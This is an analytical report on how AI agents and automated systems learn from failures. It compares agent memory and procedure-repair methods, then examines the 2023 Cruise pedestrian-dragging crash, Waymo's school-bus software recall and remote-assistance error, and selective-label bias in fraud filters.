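The Decoder's *Meta AI uses a second AI agent as a memory coach* reports that supplying the full memory at every step did worse than selective reminders. This agrees with Sentry's results, and here the working agent was a much stronger model. A version that always sent a reminder was competitive but less consistent. In one case, a reminder helped when a customer claimed to have Gold status. The memory agent told the working agent to rely on the airline's record, which listed him as a regular customer. But the memory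 agent can be wrong, and it sometimes placed too much confidence in a guess.

### Repairing the procedure itself

*ANNEAL* (Hakim, Guo and colleagues, 2026) changes an agent's procedure instead of giving the agent advice. A planning program chooses each step from a set of definitions, which state what must be true before the step and what the step changes. Suppose a booking system keeps rejecting corporate cards on certain dates. ANNEAL finds the step responsible and has a language model propose a fix in a fixed format, such as a new precondition that checks for blocked dates.

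The program scores the proposed patch:

score = 0.40 × plausibility + 0.25 × consistency + 0.25 × usefulness − 0.10 × risk − cost penalty

The patch's score must reach 0.18. Two further checks can reject the patch whatever its score, for instance if it allows a prohibited action. ANNEAL then tests it up to eight times in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment, and it normally has to succeed in at least 80 per cent of these trials. ANNEAL records where each patch came from and can undo it if later tasks go badly.

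In tests where the same fault kept recurring, ANNEAL's patches reduced the failure rate on held-out cases to zero. Two agents without such patches failed on the fault in 72 to 100 per cent of those cases, although they often recovered later in the run. Such recovery matters a lot in ordinary use. Reflexion completed 98.7 per cent of online shopping tasks, compared with 94.7 per cent for ANNEAL.

The experiments provide little evidence about whether ANNEAL can reject a bad patch, because it accepted all of the about 14 patches in the comparison and never had to undo any. In a separate test of six sensitive changes to access rights, it did refer all six to a person before applying them.

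A new precondition can also stay in force after the problem it guards against is gone. If the company later lifts the restriction on corporate cards, ANNEAL's agent may keep avoiding them on the dates the restriction used to cover. Its bookings would still succeed with another card, so later results would not lead the program to undo the patch.

The five systems differ most in what they check and when the agent receives the result:

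| System | What it keeps | Check before keeping it | When it affects the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry | Recovery lessons | The agent recovered within ten rounds | After a matching failure |
| FGSE | Lessons with four fields | Tests with and without the lesson | When the precondition matches |
| WikiTrace | Lessons linked to past runs | None | From the start, with evidence on request |
| Meta's memory agent | Facts and attempts from the current task | The memory agent's own judgement | When a reminder seems useful |
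| ANNEAL | Changes to a procedure | Scores, vetoes and trial runs | Whenever the planner considers the step |

### Cost and dependence on verifiers

Sentry used 54 per cent more text than the agent alone. It added 46 seconds per task on Mind2Web Replay, but saved 46 seconds on AppWorld because the agent spent less time stuck. WikiTrace cost 17 per cent more per task than the same lessons without links.

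FGSE's tests cost more to run. It can propose three lessons after every run, each with 40 test cases, and the most efficient settings in the paper needed 20 to 40 verifier calls per lesson. That is reasonable for a lesson that will apply to thousands of customers, but for a failure that happens twice a year, it would be cheaper to have an engineer read the lesson. The tests would also need a separate copy of the shop's website, as Hippo's repeated attempts would.

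The tests can't be more reliable than their verifier. FGSE excludes any case that it can't score reliably, which suits bookings and software but rules out tasks such as writing a tactful reply to a complaint. Replacing its programmed verifiers with a language model raised the share of harmful lessons from 3.6 to 9.4 per cent, almost as high as with no counterexamples.

Sentry doesn't need correct answers, but its judgements are less reliable. Two members of the research team reviewed 99 episodes without knowing the verifier's decisions, and agreed with it in 81.8 per cent. Agreement was lowest on software tasks, at 76.9 per cent. Almost one in five of the verifier's judgements was therefore probably wrong, and some of these errors would have put a bad lesson into the playbook.

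### Shared errors and small models

An agent and its checker can make the same mistake, especially when they are the same model, as in Sentry. For instance, a model that mistakes a customer's latest order for their first may fail to detect the error when it acts as the checker, and Sentry would then not intervene. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested separate models for the two roles.

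FGSE avoids part of this problem because programs score the results. But a language model still proposes the lesson and generates some of the test cases, so a situation it overlooks when writing the lesson may also be missing from the tests. In the jacket example, a model that didn't think of a search outage would leave out both the condition "and other searches work" and the two counterexamples that show why the condition is needed.

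Most of these results also come from small or older models. FGSE's tests used GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1, and ANNEAL's patches came from GPT-4o-mini. Ji and colleagues repeated their comparison on two benchmarks with the larger GPT-OSS-120B, and Sentry raised the WebShop reward from 0.192 to 0.531. Again, purchases rose sharply, from 28 to 92, but exact matches rose only from 7 to 12.

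A stronger model may be better at ignoring lessons that don't apply. WikiTrace's agent, which used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, gained 7.5 points when all its lessons were in the context, even without the links. Ji and colleagues expect showing lessons only when needed to matter more as memories grow and runs get longer. This is plausible because GPT-5.6 Sol's results on coding tasks eventually fell as its memory grew, but Ji and colleagues tested an always-visible playbook only on the 9-billion-parameter model.

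## Cruise's pull-over rule in the October 2023 crash

A vehicle that misidentifies a failure after a crash can injure someone. On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a company majority-owned by General Motors (GM), hit a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car threw her into its path. The taxi stopped, then pulled over while she was still underneath.

Cruise's engineers wrote the pull-over recovery rule, so the car hadn't learned it from earlier crashes. The case is still relevant to learned rules because they also link a failure signature to an action. If the software misidentifies the failure, it will take the wrong action whether engineers wrote the rule or the system learned it.

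Cruise's *Informational Filing Concerning Public Release of Quinn Emanuel Investigation Report* (2024) gives the most detailed account of the crash. It contains a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise and GM hired, and a technical annex by the engineering firm Exponent, which relied on data from Cruise.

### From the first impact to the final stop

At about 9.29 pm, the robotaxi and a Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light, with the robotaxi in the right-hand lane. Both set off when the light turned green. On the far side of the junction, a woman was crossing against the pedestrian signal. She passed through the robotaxi's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan's driver hit her without braking and later fled. Times in the table are in seconds from the moment the robotaxi hit her.

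| Seconds | Event | Robotaxi's speed (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at about 21.7 mph | 17.6 |
| −1.17 | She separates from the Nissan | 17.9 |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane | 18.4 |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi starts to brake and steer right | 19.1 |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her | 18.6 |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her | slowing |
| 1.78 | It stops for the first time | 0 |
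| 1.83 | It starts to pull over | rising to 7.7 |
| 5.8 | It detects a wheel-speed fault and begins an immediate stop | slowing |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, about 20 feet further on | 0 |

A human driver probably couldn't have avoided the robotaxi's first impact. Exponent puts reaction times at 1.1 to 1.6 seconds even for expected hazards, and the woman landed only 0.78 seconds before the robotaxi reached her. The software had earlier warning, since it was tracking her and the Nissan and had predicted paths consistent with a collision. But it didn't account for what a collision might throw into its lane. Exponent concludes that the impact may have been unavoidable even if the robotaxi had reacted to the first collision. However, Exponent's own calculation shows that braking at the moment she landed would have been just early enough.

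The second movement is easier to judge because, according to Exponent, an attentive driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without finding out what had happened.

### How the software chose to pull over

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes a collision detection subsystem that determined whether the car would pull out of traffic or stay where it was, based on what the car had hit, where on the car the impact occurred, and how severe it seemed. Cruise redacted the exact criteria from the public version of Exponent's annex, but the main steps are clear.

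The software detected a collision, then put the other party into one of two groups: motor vehicles and other large objects, or people and small objects. Anything it couldn't identify went into the second group. Exponent therefore found that the software's intermittent recognition of the woman as a pedestrian didn't affect its response to the crash.

Next, the software estimated whether the impact was at the front, rear, left or right, using the object's tracked position just before contact. The woman was lying low in front of the car, where the laser sensors that supplied this position could detect only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The resulting track placed her beside the car, so the software recorded a side impact.

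A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. The software treated side impacts as less severe and was set to respond to them by stopping in the outermost lane. The robotaxi was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software classified the position as unacceptable and moved the car forward. Exponent calls the misclassification of the crash as a side impact the root cause of the movement and the map error a contributing factor.

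With a correct map, the robotaxi would probably have stayed where it was and not dragged the woman. But its more serious fault, the mistake about the point of impact, would have stayed hidden and could later have led a robotaxi to drag someone from a middle lane.

Some of the car's data contradicted its diagnosis of a side impact. A quarter of a second before the collision, the car had braked because it detected something directly ahead. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop, and the software briefly detected her legs under the car but didn't track them. Checking the diagnosis against these observations, as an engineer checks residuals against a signature table, could have shown that it was doubtful.

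The car eventually stopped because of another wrong diagnosis. The left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the other three, and the software classified the accumulated difference as a malfunction. It was programmed to stop immediately for that malfunction, which happened to be the right response. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, reportedly told colleagues that the cars would otherwise travel up to 100 feet or a full block looking for a place to pull over.

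### Moving or remaining in the lane

Leaving the traffic lane makes sense after many crashes. If a delivery van scrapes a robotaxi's door, the robotaxi can usually move to the kerb without hurting anyone. If it stays in the lane, another driver may run into it, passengers who get out will be standing in traffic, and an ambulance may struggle to get past. Cruise says the manoeuvre was meant to minimise safety risks and disruption, but gives no figures for how often a stationary car causes another crash.

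A car that stops for safety can still cause a crash. In August 2024, Cruise recalled 1,194 units of its driving software because it could make cars brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist approached from behind, according to *Software may cause unexpected braking* (2024), a copy of the official recall data. The recall concerned sudden braking rather than staying put after a collision, so it doesn't provide the missing figures.

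An invented example shows how the two risks compare. Suppose robotaxis have 10,000 minor side impacts, and one of them traps a person under the car. If every car stays in its lane afterward, each blocks the lane for 15 minutes, and other vehicles hit five of them. Suppose also that a 30-second check before moving would detect nine out of ten trapped people.

| Rule | Further crashes | People dragged |
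|---|---|---|
| Pull over at once | 0 | 1 |
| Always stay | 5 | 0 |
| Stay 30 seconds, check, then pull over if clear | 0.17 | 0.1 |

The choice between the first two rules depends on whether dragging one person is worse than five further crashes. The third rule avoids most of both harms, because 30 seconds is a thirtieth of the time a stationary car would block the lane. The real advantage would be smaller if following drivers are most likely to hit a stopped car in the first few seconds, before they notice it.

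Cruise staff in Arizona, who monitored the fleet around the clock, might have made such a check. The car sent them a three-second video of the collision, but it had already started to pull over by the time the video appeared on their screens (Fortune, 2024). Its first stop had lasted about a twentieth of a second. Holding the car still until someone had watched the video would have given staff a chance to intervene, though one person might still have missed a pedestrian who was only partly visible on camera.

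### Tests that could have exposed the fault

Ordinary driving was unlikely to reveal this fault before it hurt someone, because engineers would have seen very few examples of what the rule did after a car hit a person. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, later analysed 2,759 Cruise reports about avoiding pedestrians and behaviour after collisions. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), only five of the incidents involved a collision between a Cruise vehicle and a pedestrian, and three of those caused injuries.

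Engineers could have collected many more cases on a closed test track. They could have laid a dummy in the lane in different positions, driven into it at low speed, and compared the side of impact the car recorded with the true one. They could also have repeated the test in simulation with more body positions and with part of the dummy hidden from the sensors. These cases are equivalent to the counterexamples used to test an agent's lesson.

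Engineers could test the rule itself by deliberately introducing errors. For example, they could simulate a frontal collision, force the software to record it as a side impact, and observe what the car does. They could also move the lane edge on the map. Testing each error separately might not be enough, since the dragging on 2 October probably required both. Engineers could run these tests without predicting why the software would make a mistake.

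It could also have led to a stricter condition for moving, such as requiring positive evidence that nobody is under the car. The existing rule let the car move when the software had detected no reason to stay. The software treated unidentified objects as people when estimating severity, so similar caution about the point of impact would have fit the rest of the design.

These tests are easier to think of after the crash than before it. Exponent didn't review Cruise's overall safety processes, so we can't tell from its report which of these tests Cruise had already tried. But after the crash, Cruise investigated the fault by searching past driving data and running extensive simulations of similar situations. This suggests it had the tools to find the problem earlier, if someone had thought to simulate a person lying in front of the car.

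### The recall and the estimate of recurrence

On 3 October, Cruise's engineers and safety staff asked whether to take the fleet off the road until they had a quick fix to help the cars detect people underneath them or outside the area immediately around them. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided that the data didn't justify grounding the fleet, given the cars' overall safety record. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". The robotaxis therefore kept operating with the same rule for another three weeks.

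Cruise finished its review on 23 October. Three days later, it estimated that the fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. It paused its driverless fleet the same day, citing its estimate, a decision by California's regulator and the need to improve public trust.

Cruise's estimate is a rate per mile, so the number of crashes also depends on how far the fleet drives. If 950 cars each drove 100 miles a day, they would cover 10 million miles in about 15 weeks and 100 million in just under three years. Cruise had driven a little over five million miles in total when the crash occurred. The chance of at least one such collision in five million miles would be 39 per cent at a rate of one per 10 million miles, but only 5 per cent at one per 100 million. A single crash can't determine the rate, but this one fits Cruise's figure of one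 per 10 million better.

Driving more miles would have been a poor test. To establish with 95 per cent confidence that such collisions happened less than once in 10 million miles, Cruise would have needed to drive about 30 million miles without one, six times its total. For a rate below one in 100 million miles, it would have needed 300 million.

The recall, which Cruise submitted on 2 November, covered 950 units of its driverless software, all with the defect. The remedy was an update to the collision detection subsystem. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Improperly Respond After a Crash* (2023) records that Cruise had already installed the update in cars with human supervisors and would install it in driverless cars before they returned to service.

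According to Cruise, a car with the update would have remained stationary on 2 October. In the terms used for agents, this is evidence of repair. Evidence of prevention would have to include other collisions in which the old software chose wrongly, as well as minor scrapes after which the car should still pull over. Cruise didn't explain in its recall report whether the update improved the estimate of where an impact occurred or made the car stay put more often. Staying put more often would protect people even when the estimate was wrong, but would also leave more cars standing in traffic.

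### What regulators could learn

Regulators could question the pull-over rule only if they knew that the car had moved again. On the morning of 3 October, more than 100 Cruise employees had heard about the dragging, but nobody explained it in that day's meetings with NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Quinn Emanuel concludes that staff tried to show both agencies a 45-second video of the whole crash, though connection problems probably kept officials from seeing all of it clearly. City officials who saw the video without interruption that afternoon immediately asked whether the car had moved with the woman underneath.

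NHTSA received the full video a few hours after its meeting, but Cruise's first two written reports to the agency left out the second movement. The DMV disputes that Cruise showed it the full video on 3 October. It received a copy ten days later, after learning about the second movement from another agency. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise intended to mislead regulators, though it didn't interview the regulators.

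The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, citing the car's behaviour and the omission, which it said had hindered its assessment of the cars' safety. Vogt resigned, and in December the company laid off 24 per cent of its employees, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). By the time NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, Cruise had ceased operations and none of its driving software was in use on public roads.

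## Waymo's software fix for stopped school buses

Cruise shut down before its update had been tested much on public roads. Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, kept its cars in service after a software update to correct how they behaved around school buses. The cars still passed some stopped buses after the update, but whether they did so less often is much harder to establish.

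A US school bus that stops for children flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign, called the stop arm, from its side. Every state requires drivers to stop for these signals, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025).

### Violations in Atlanta and Austin

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car with no safety operator approached a stopped school bus in Atlanta from a side street. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus near children who were getting off, turned left and continued past the extended stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after a media report, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so the agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

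The news from Atlanta led the Austin Independent School District, in Texas, to review recordings from its bus cameras. A district police official said in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* that no bus driver had reported a Waymo car. By 20 November, the district had found 19 violations since the start of the school year, about 1.5 a week. In one, a car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

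NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* reports that Waymo wrote to Austin ISD on 5 November that it had made "certain software updates" to improve its cars' behaviour around school buses. Five of the 19 violations came after that letter. In *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), the district replied that the updates clearly weren't working as intended. It demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5.20 to 9.30 am and from 3 to 7 pm on school days until the company could guarantee that its cars would obey the law, but Waymo refused.

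Those five violations are weaker evidence against the fix than the district assumed. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company installed the update in stages between 5 and 17 November. The last of the 19 violations was on 14 November, so some or all of the five cars may still have had the old software. The letter was premature, though, because it led the district to believe the updates were already in place.

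The violation on 1 December is harder to excuse because every car had the update by then. District police said the bus had been stopped for nearly a minute when the Waymo car passed it, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*.

The head of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo on 24 November whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo announced one on 5 December and filed it on 10 December as recall 25E-084. It covered 3,067 vehicles, all owned by Waymo and already updated, so the recall documented the fix without changing the cars. Waymo said in the announcement that it believed the fixes were sufficient (Axios, 2025, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*).

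### How the cars came to drive on

Waymo reported a defect in which its cars slowed or stopped for a school bus, then proceeded while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The cars have features that keep them from delaying "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. While a car was waiting for a school bus, the software could classify the car as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the road.

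These features predated the trouble, which began with a software release dated 20 August 2025 that changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. Waymo deployed it widely in mid-September, after which the software sometimes wrongly classified a waiting car as blocking a bus. The rule about priority vehicles hadn't changed, so an engineer who reviewed only the rule would have found nothing to correct. But the rule effectively applied in more situations, because a different part of the software determined when its condition was met.

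Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October while analysing a rise in the rate at which cars passed school buses. On 30 October, the company decided to issue a fix before its next regular release. The fix makes cars prioritise staying stopped for a bus with active signals over getting out of the way. As in the Cruise crash, the car had correctly stopped before a second rule made it move.

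This explanation doesn't cover every recorded case. Atlanta's schools reported six violations starting in May, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). The software release that Waymo blames came out three months later. Waymo also linked only 12 citations to the defect, all from the period between 25 September and 14 November. Even if all 12 were from Austin, seven of the Austin district's 19 violations had another cause, or Waymo had not yet linked them to the defect.

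The fix may therefore have removed the cause Waymo found and left others in place. Zhao and colleagues similarly found that agents' lessons often repaired one failure without preventing the next.

### A wrong answer from a remote worker

At about 7.55 am on 12 January 2026, eight weeks after Waymo finished installing the update, an empty Waymo car in Austin approached a school bus that had stopped on the other side of the road to pick up students. The bus was flashing its red lights and had extended two stop arms. It was daylight and the weather was clear. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop.

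The car then sent the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, a service in which people elsewhere give driverless cars information or advice. By the time a worker in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", four other vehicles had driven past the bus. The Waymo car set off too, with the stop arms still out, and the car behind it followed. This account comes from the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Nobody was hurt, and the board has not yet determined a probable cause.

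On a bus camera, this looks the same as the defect in the recall, because in both cases the car stops, waits and drives on too early. But the recall update decides between two goals when the software has registered that a bus has active signals. Here the software had just received the answer that the signals were off. Driving on is the correct response to a school bus in that state, so the new priority would have made no difference, even if it worked perfectly.

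Tests of the driving software alone could easily miss the worker's error. If engineers replay the encounter in a simulator and supply the right answer in the worker's place, the simulated car waits and the software passes. To find the fault, they would also have to test the workers, using the pictures, time limits and wording they normally work with. The NTSB hasn't explained why the worker answered "No". The picture may have been poor, for example, or a still image may have been taken between flashes of the bus's lights.

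Suppose, for illustration, that workers get this question from Waymo's cars about 1,000 active school buses a week and answer wrongly 0.5 per cent of the time. They would send five cars a week past stopped buses. Requiring a second worker to confirm each "No" would reduce that to about one car every 40 weeks if the two workers' mistakes were independent, but they probably wouldn't be, because both workers would be looking at the same pictures.

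A better safeguard might be to keep the car still whenever its own cameras detect an extended stop arm, regardless of the worker's answer. The car would then sometimes wait behind a parked bus because the stop arm was stuck or the car had misidentified the bus as active, so it would need another way to get moving again. Whichever safeguard Waymo chose, it should also change the procedure its workers follow, because an update to the cars can't do that.

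Before the January incident, NHTSA had already asked Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance around stopped buses, the criteria for letting a car proceed, and how the company changes the workers' interface. It made the request in *Information Request ID PE25013-1*, sent on 3 December 2025.

### Four hours with seven buses

Waymo and the Austin district also worked together to record the buses' lights. School Transportation News' *waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* describes a four-hour session with two Waymo cars and seven buses. The focus on lights suggests that Waymo suspected a problem with recognising active signals, which would be a different fault from the one in the recall. The prompt that the car sent on 12 January fits that suspicion, since the car would not have needed to send it if it had recognised the signals with high confidence.

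Such a session is good for collecting pictures of different lights, but it can't show that a rare failure has stopped. If each car met a bus every two minutes, the session would produce 240 encounters. If the cars wrongly passed 2 in every 1,000 stopped buses, they would still have about a 62 per cent chance of getting through all 240 without a mistake.

Neither Waymo nor the district has published results. In a statement in The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows*, Waymo said it was "reviewing these learnings" and had seen "material improvement" since its update. According to The Verge Today, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate hearing that the company was examining each incident and had already added some of the resulting fixes to its software. He didn't commit to keeping the cars away from school buses in the meantime.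 School Transportation News reports two or three more violations after the session.

The safety researcher Koopman objects to this in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*. He counts at least two failed attempts at a fix and accuses Waymo of choosing to leave children in avoidable danger. His argument doesn't depend on whether the fix reduced the number of violations. Suspending the service for eight hours on school days would have protected the children whatever the cause was, but Waymo would have lost rides and the data that would show whether a fix works.

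### Reading the counts

The public counts point in different directions:

| Source of the count | Up to 17 November 2025 | Reported later |
|---|---|---|
| Austin schools | 19 | 5 by 12 January 2026 |
| Atlanta schools | 6 | 3 by 29 January 2026 |
| NHTSA's investigation | Less than half of the total | More than half of the total |

The later Austin figure, 24, comes from FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, though other reports from the same weeks give 22 or 23. The NTSB mentions a further incident on 14 January. The later Atlanta figure, three, comes from Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026), and some of those cases may be older ones that the schools found late.

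Austin's drop from 19 violations to 5 is compatible with a modest improvement or with none, because the period after the fix was shorter. If schools were closed for three of the eight weeks after the fix, over Thanksgiving and the winter break, Austin recorded five violations in five weeks of school, or one a week, compared with 1.5 a week before. At the old rate, the district would have expected seven or eight violations in those five weeks, and the chance of getting five or fewer by luck is about 24 per cent.

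The amount of driving may have changed as well. If Waymo drove 50% more miles in Austin after the fix, the rate per mile fell by more than half. If it drove a third fewer miles, the rate didn't fall. The available fleet figures are national and don't show how many cars were in Austin at eight in the morning. NHTSA estimated the fleet at 2,000 cars in October 2025, the recall covered 3,067 in December, and a recall over construction zones covered 3,871 in June 2026, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026).

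### The recall query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The query will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The agency acted because most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. The query is not a finding that the fix failed, and NHTSA treats the total number of incidents as confidential (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*, 2026).

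We can learn little about the fix from "a majority" without the total and the dates. Suppose NHTSA counted 100 incidents over 9 weeks of school between when the faulty software was widely deployed and when the fix was completed, and about 35 weeks of school since then, with the same amount of driving each week.

| Incidents after the fix | Weekly rate before | Weekly rate after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
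| 60 of 100 | 4.4 | 1.7 | Down by about 60 per cent |
| 80 of 100 | 2.2 | 2.3 | Almost none |
| 95 of 100 | 0.6 | 2.7 | Up almost fivefold |

In all three rows, most incidents came after the fix, but in the first row the fix was still a considerable success. The true "before" period may also be much longer than nine weeks, because NHTSA asked Waymo for incidents going back three years. If so, a majority in the single year after the fix would be much worse news for Waymo.

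People also started looking harder after the Atlanta report, which would raise the later count even if the cars behaved as before. Until then, nobody in Austin was checking bus footage for Waymo cars. The district could go back through its old recordings, so this affects its own series less, but a city without cameras on its buses can't do the same.

NHTSA evidently has records that the public doesn't. The two school districts reported 25 violations by the time the fix was complete and only eight or nine more by the end of January. If NHTSA's total includes all 25, there must have been at least 26 later incidents for the majority to have happened after the fix. According to Bot Mutiny, the agency's summary lists only eight citations from Austin, so the agency may have left out many of the early violations, or most of its cases may have come from Waymo itself.

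Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. If this is correct, it is better evidence of improvement than the Austin figures from the previous winter. There were about 20 weeks of school between the end of March and the query. Even one violation a week in Austin would have led to about 20 citations, and luck can't plausibly explain having none.

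That inference assumes that Austin's cameras kept running, that the district kept sending out citations and that Waymo's cars drove near its buses as often as before. Violations can also go uncited. In the earliest incident in Waymo's recall report, a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then carried on. Waymo found the incident by monitoring its fleet, and it never led to a citation.

Even a real improvement since March wouldn't show that the November update worked. Violations continued for at least two months after it, and Waymo was adding more fixes during the winter. Any of those later fixes, or better instructions for the remote workers, could have caused the improvement.

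### Failures per encounter

The most useful measure of the fix would be the share of stopped buses that the cars passed illegally:

failure rate = illegal passes ÷ encounters with a stopped school bus whose signals are active

Suppose Waymo's cars illegally passed 20 of the 10,000 stopped buses they encountered before the fix and 30 of 30,000 after it. The number of violations rose, but the rate fell from 2 to 1 per 1,000 encounters. Dividing by encounters adjusts for longer periods, more cars, school holidays and busier routes. Comparing similar encounters would still be useful, because dark winter mornings may be harder for the cameras than September mornings.

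Waymo says its cars safely handle "thousands" of school bus encounters a week across the country, Blad reports. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop in failures from 2 to 1 per 1,000 encounters, with the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, Waymo would need about 24,000 encounters before the fix and as many after it. At 3,000 encounters a week, each set would take eight weeks. The update had been in every car for only about three weeks when Waymo filed the recall.

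The rate also depends on who counts the encounters. If Waymo's software counts them, a bus whose lights it fails to recognise may be left out of both the failure count and the encounter count, which would make the rate look better than it is. The buses can supply an independent record. The cameras on Austin's buses send in footage only when they detect a possible violation, so they record failures but not successes. If the buses also logged when and where each stop arm was out, Waymo could match those logs against the positions of its cars to get a complete list of encounters.

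Comparing the cars with human drivers requires the same rate. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025) quotes Peña as saying that the November update had made performance around school buses "better than human drivers". FOX 7 Austin reports more than 7,000 violations by drivers of all kinds, of which Waymo's 24 would be about 0.3 per cent. Waymo's cars did better than average only if they made up more than 0.3 per cent of the vehicles that met a stopped bus, and nobody has published that share. Waymo often says that its cars injure far fewer pedestrians than human drivers do, which may well be true but doesn't show how often they stop for buses.

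### Missing details of the software change

In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its vehicles had encountered a stopped school bus, but no such figure is public. In the separate inquiry into a Waymo car that hit a child in Santa Monica, the public copy of Waymo's answers leaves the counts of school zone trips blank.

The recall report describes the new priority in one sentence. It mentions "successful validation" of the update, but not which situations Waymo tested, how many, or what failure rate it would accept. The same release contained other, unspecified improvements to behaviour around school buses, so even a clear fall in violations couldn't be credited to the new priority alone. Waymo must have at least some of the missing numbers, because it noticed the problem when the rate of passes rose, and it compared its cars with human drivers before deciding on the recall.

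Waymo also told reporters that it welcomed a discussion of how recall procedures should apply to software that changes over time, according to EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*. A recall identifies one defect and one remedy, but Waymo's cars receive new releases regularly, and an ordinary release caused this defect. If a car passes a stopped bus a year after the remedy, NHTSA needs to know which version the car was running, and what instructions any remote worker had sent it, to find out whether the old fault has come back or a different one has produced the same result.

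## Fraud filters that never see what they wrongly block

Online shops use filters to score each card payment for fraud and refuse those above a threshold. If a filter lets a stolen card through, the cardholder will probably notice the charge and dispute it, and engineers can add the payment to their examples of fraud. But if it refuses an honest customer, she may buy elsewhere or give up, usually leaving no evidence that the payment was good.

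In machine learning, a label is the true outcome attached to a case, here "fraud" or "honest". Labels are selective when earlier decisions determine which cases get them. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) gives the example of bail, where a judge must release a defendant for the court to find out whether he returns for the hearing. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the same problem for any AI system meant to improve on the decisions that produced its data.

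### Retraining without the missing outcomes

Engineers retraining a fraud filter can leave out the payments it blocked. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat's 2018 talk about the payment company Stripe, describes a model that engineers retrained after a year with the same method and the same amount of data. The new model was much worse because the old one had blocked so much fraud that few examples were left to learn from. In the abstract of an earlier talk, Manapat warns that a model trained this way will be biased towards the fraud that still gets through.

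Leaving out the blocked cases can also make a model more confident in a mistake. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, construct an extreme case, which is easiest to follow as a story about a lender. The lender has two kinds of applicant, and everyone in both groups would repay. Its model has one adjustable number, θ, which can't be negative:

chance of repayment, first kind (90 per cent of applicants) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^θ)

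chance of repayment, second kind (10 per cent) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−θ)

The lender accepts anyone whose estimated chance of repaying is at least 50 per cent. With θ = 0, it accepts everybody. If it had outcomes for all applicants, retraining would always return θ to 0. Suppose the lender starts with θ = 0.1 instead. Applicants of the first kind get an estimate of 47.5 per cent, so the lender rejects them. All the borrowers are of the second kind and all of them repay, so retraining raises θ as far as the program allows. If the limit is 5, the estimate for the first kind drops to 0.7 per cent, although none of them has ever defaulted.

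The example is contrived because raising one group's estimate automatically lowers the other's. A model with a separate number for each group would leave the first group at 47.5 per cent. But it would still reject that group, however much data it had about the second.

The other option is to count every blocked case as fraud. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) calls this common practice. Suppose a bank gets 10,000 account applications a month, 100 of them fraudulent, and its filter blocks 5 per cent of the honest applicants, or 495 people. If engineers label those 495 as fraudsters, 83 per cent of the "fraud" examples in the next training set will be honest people.

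The usual check doesn't reveal the mistake. Engineers set the new model's threshold so that it flags 5 per cent of the 9,405 applicants still labelled honest, or 470. If the model has also learned to flag people like the 495 honest applicants who were mislabelled, it will reject 965 of the 9,900 honest applicants. The real rate of wrongful rejection is then almost 10 per cent, but the engineers measure 5 per cent because they count only the applicants labelled honest.

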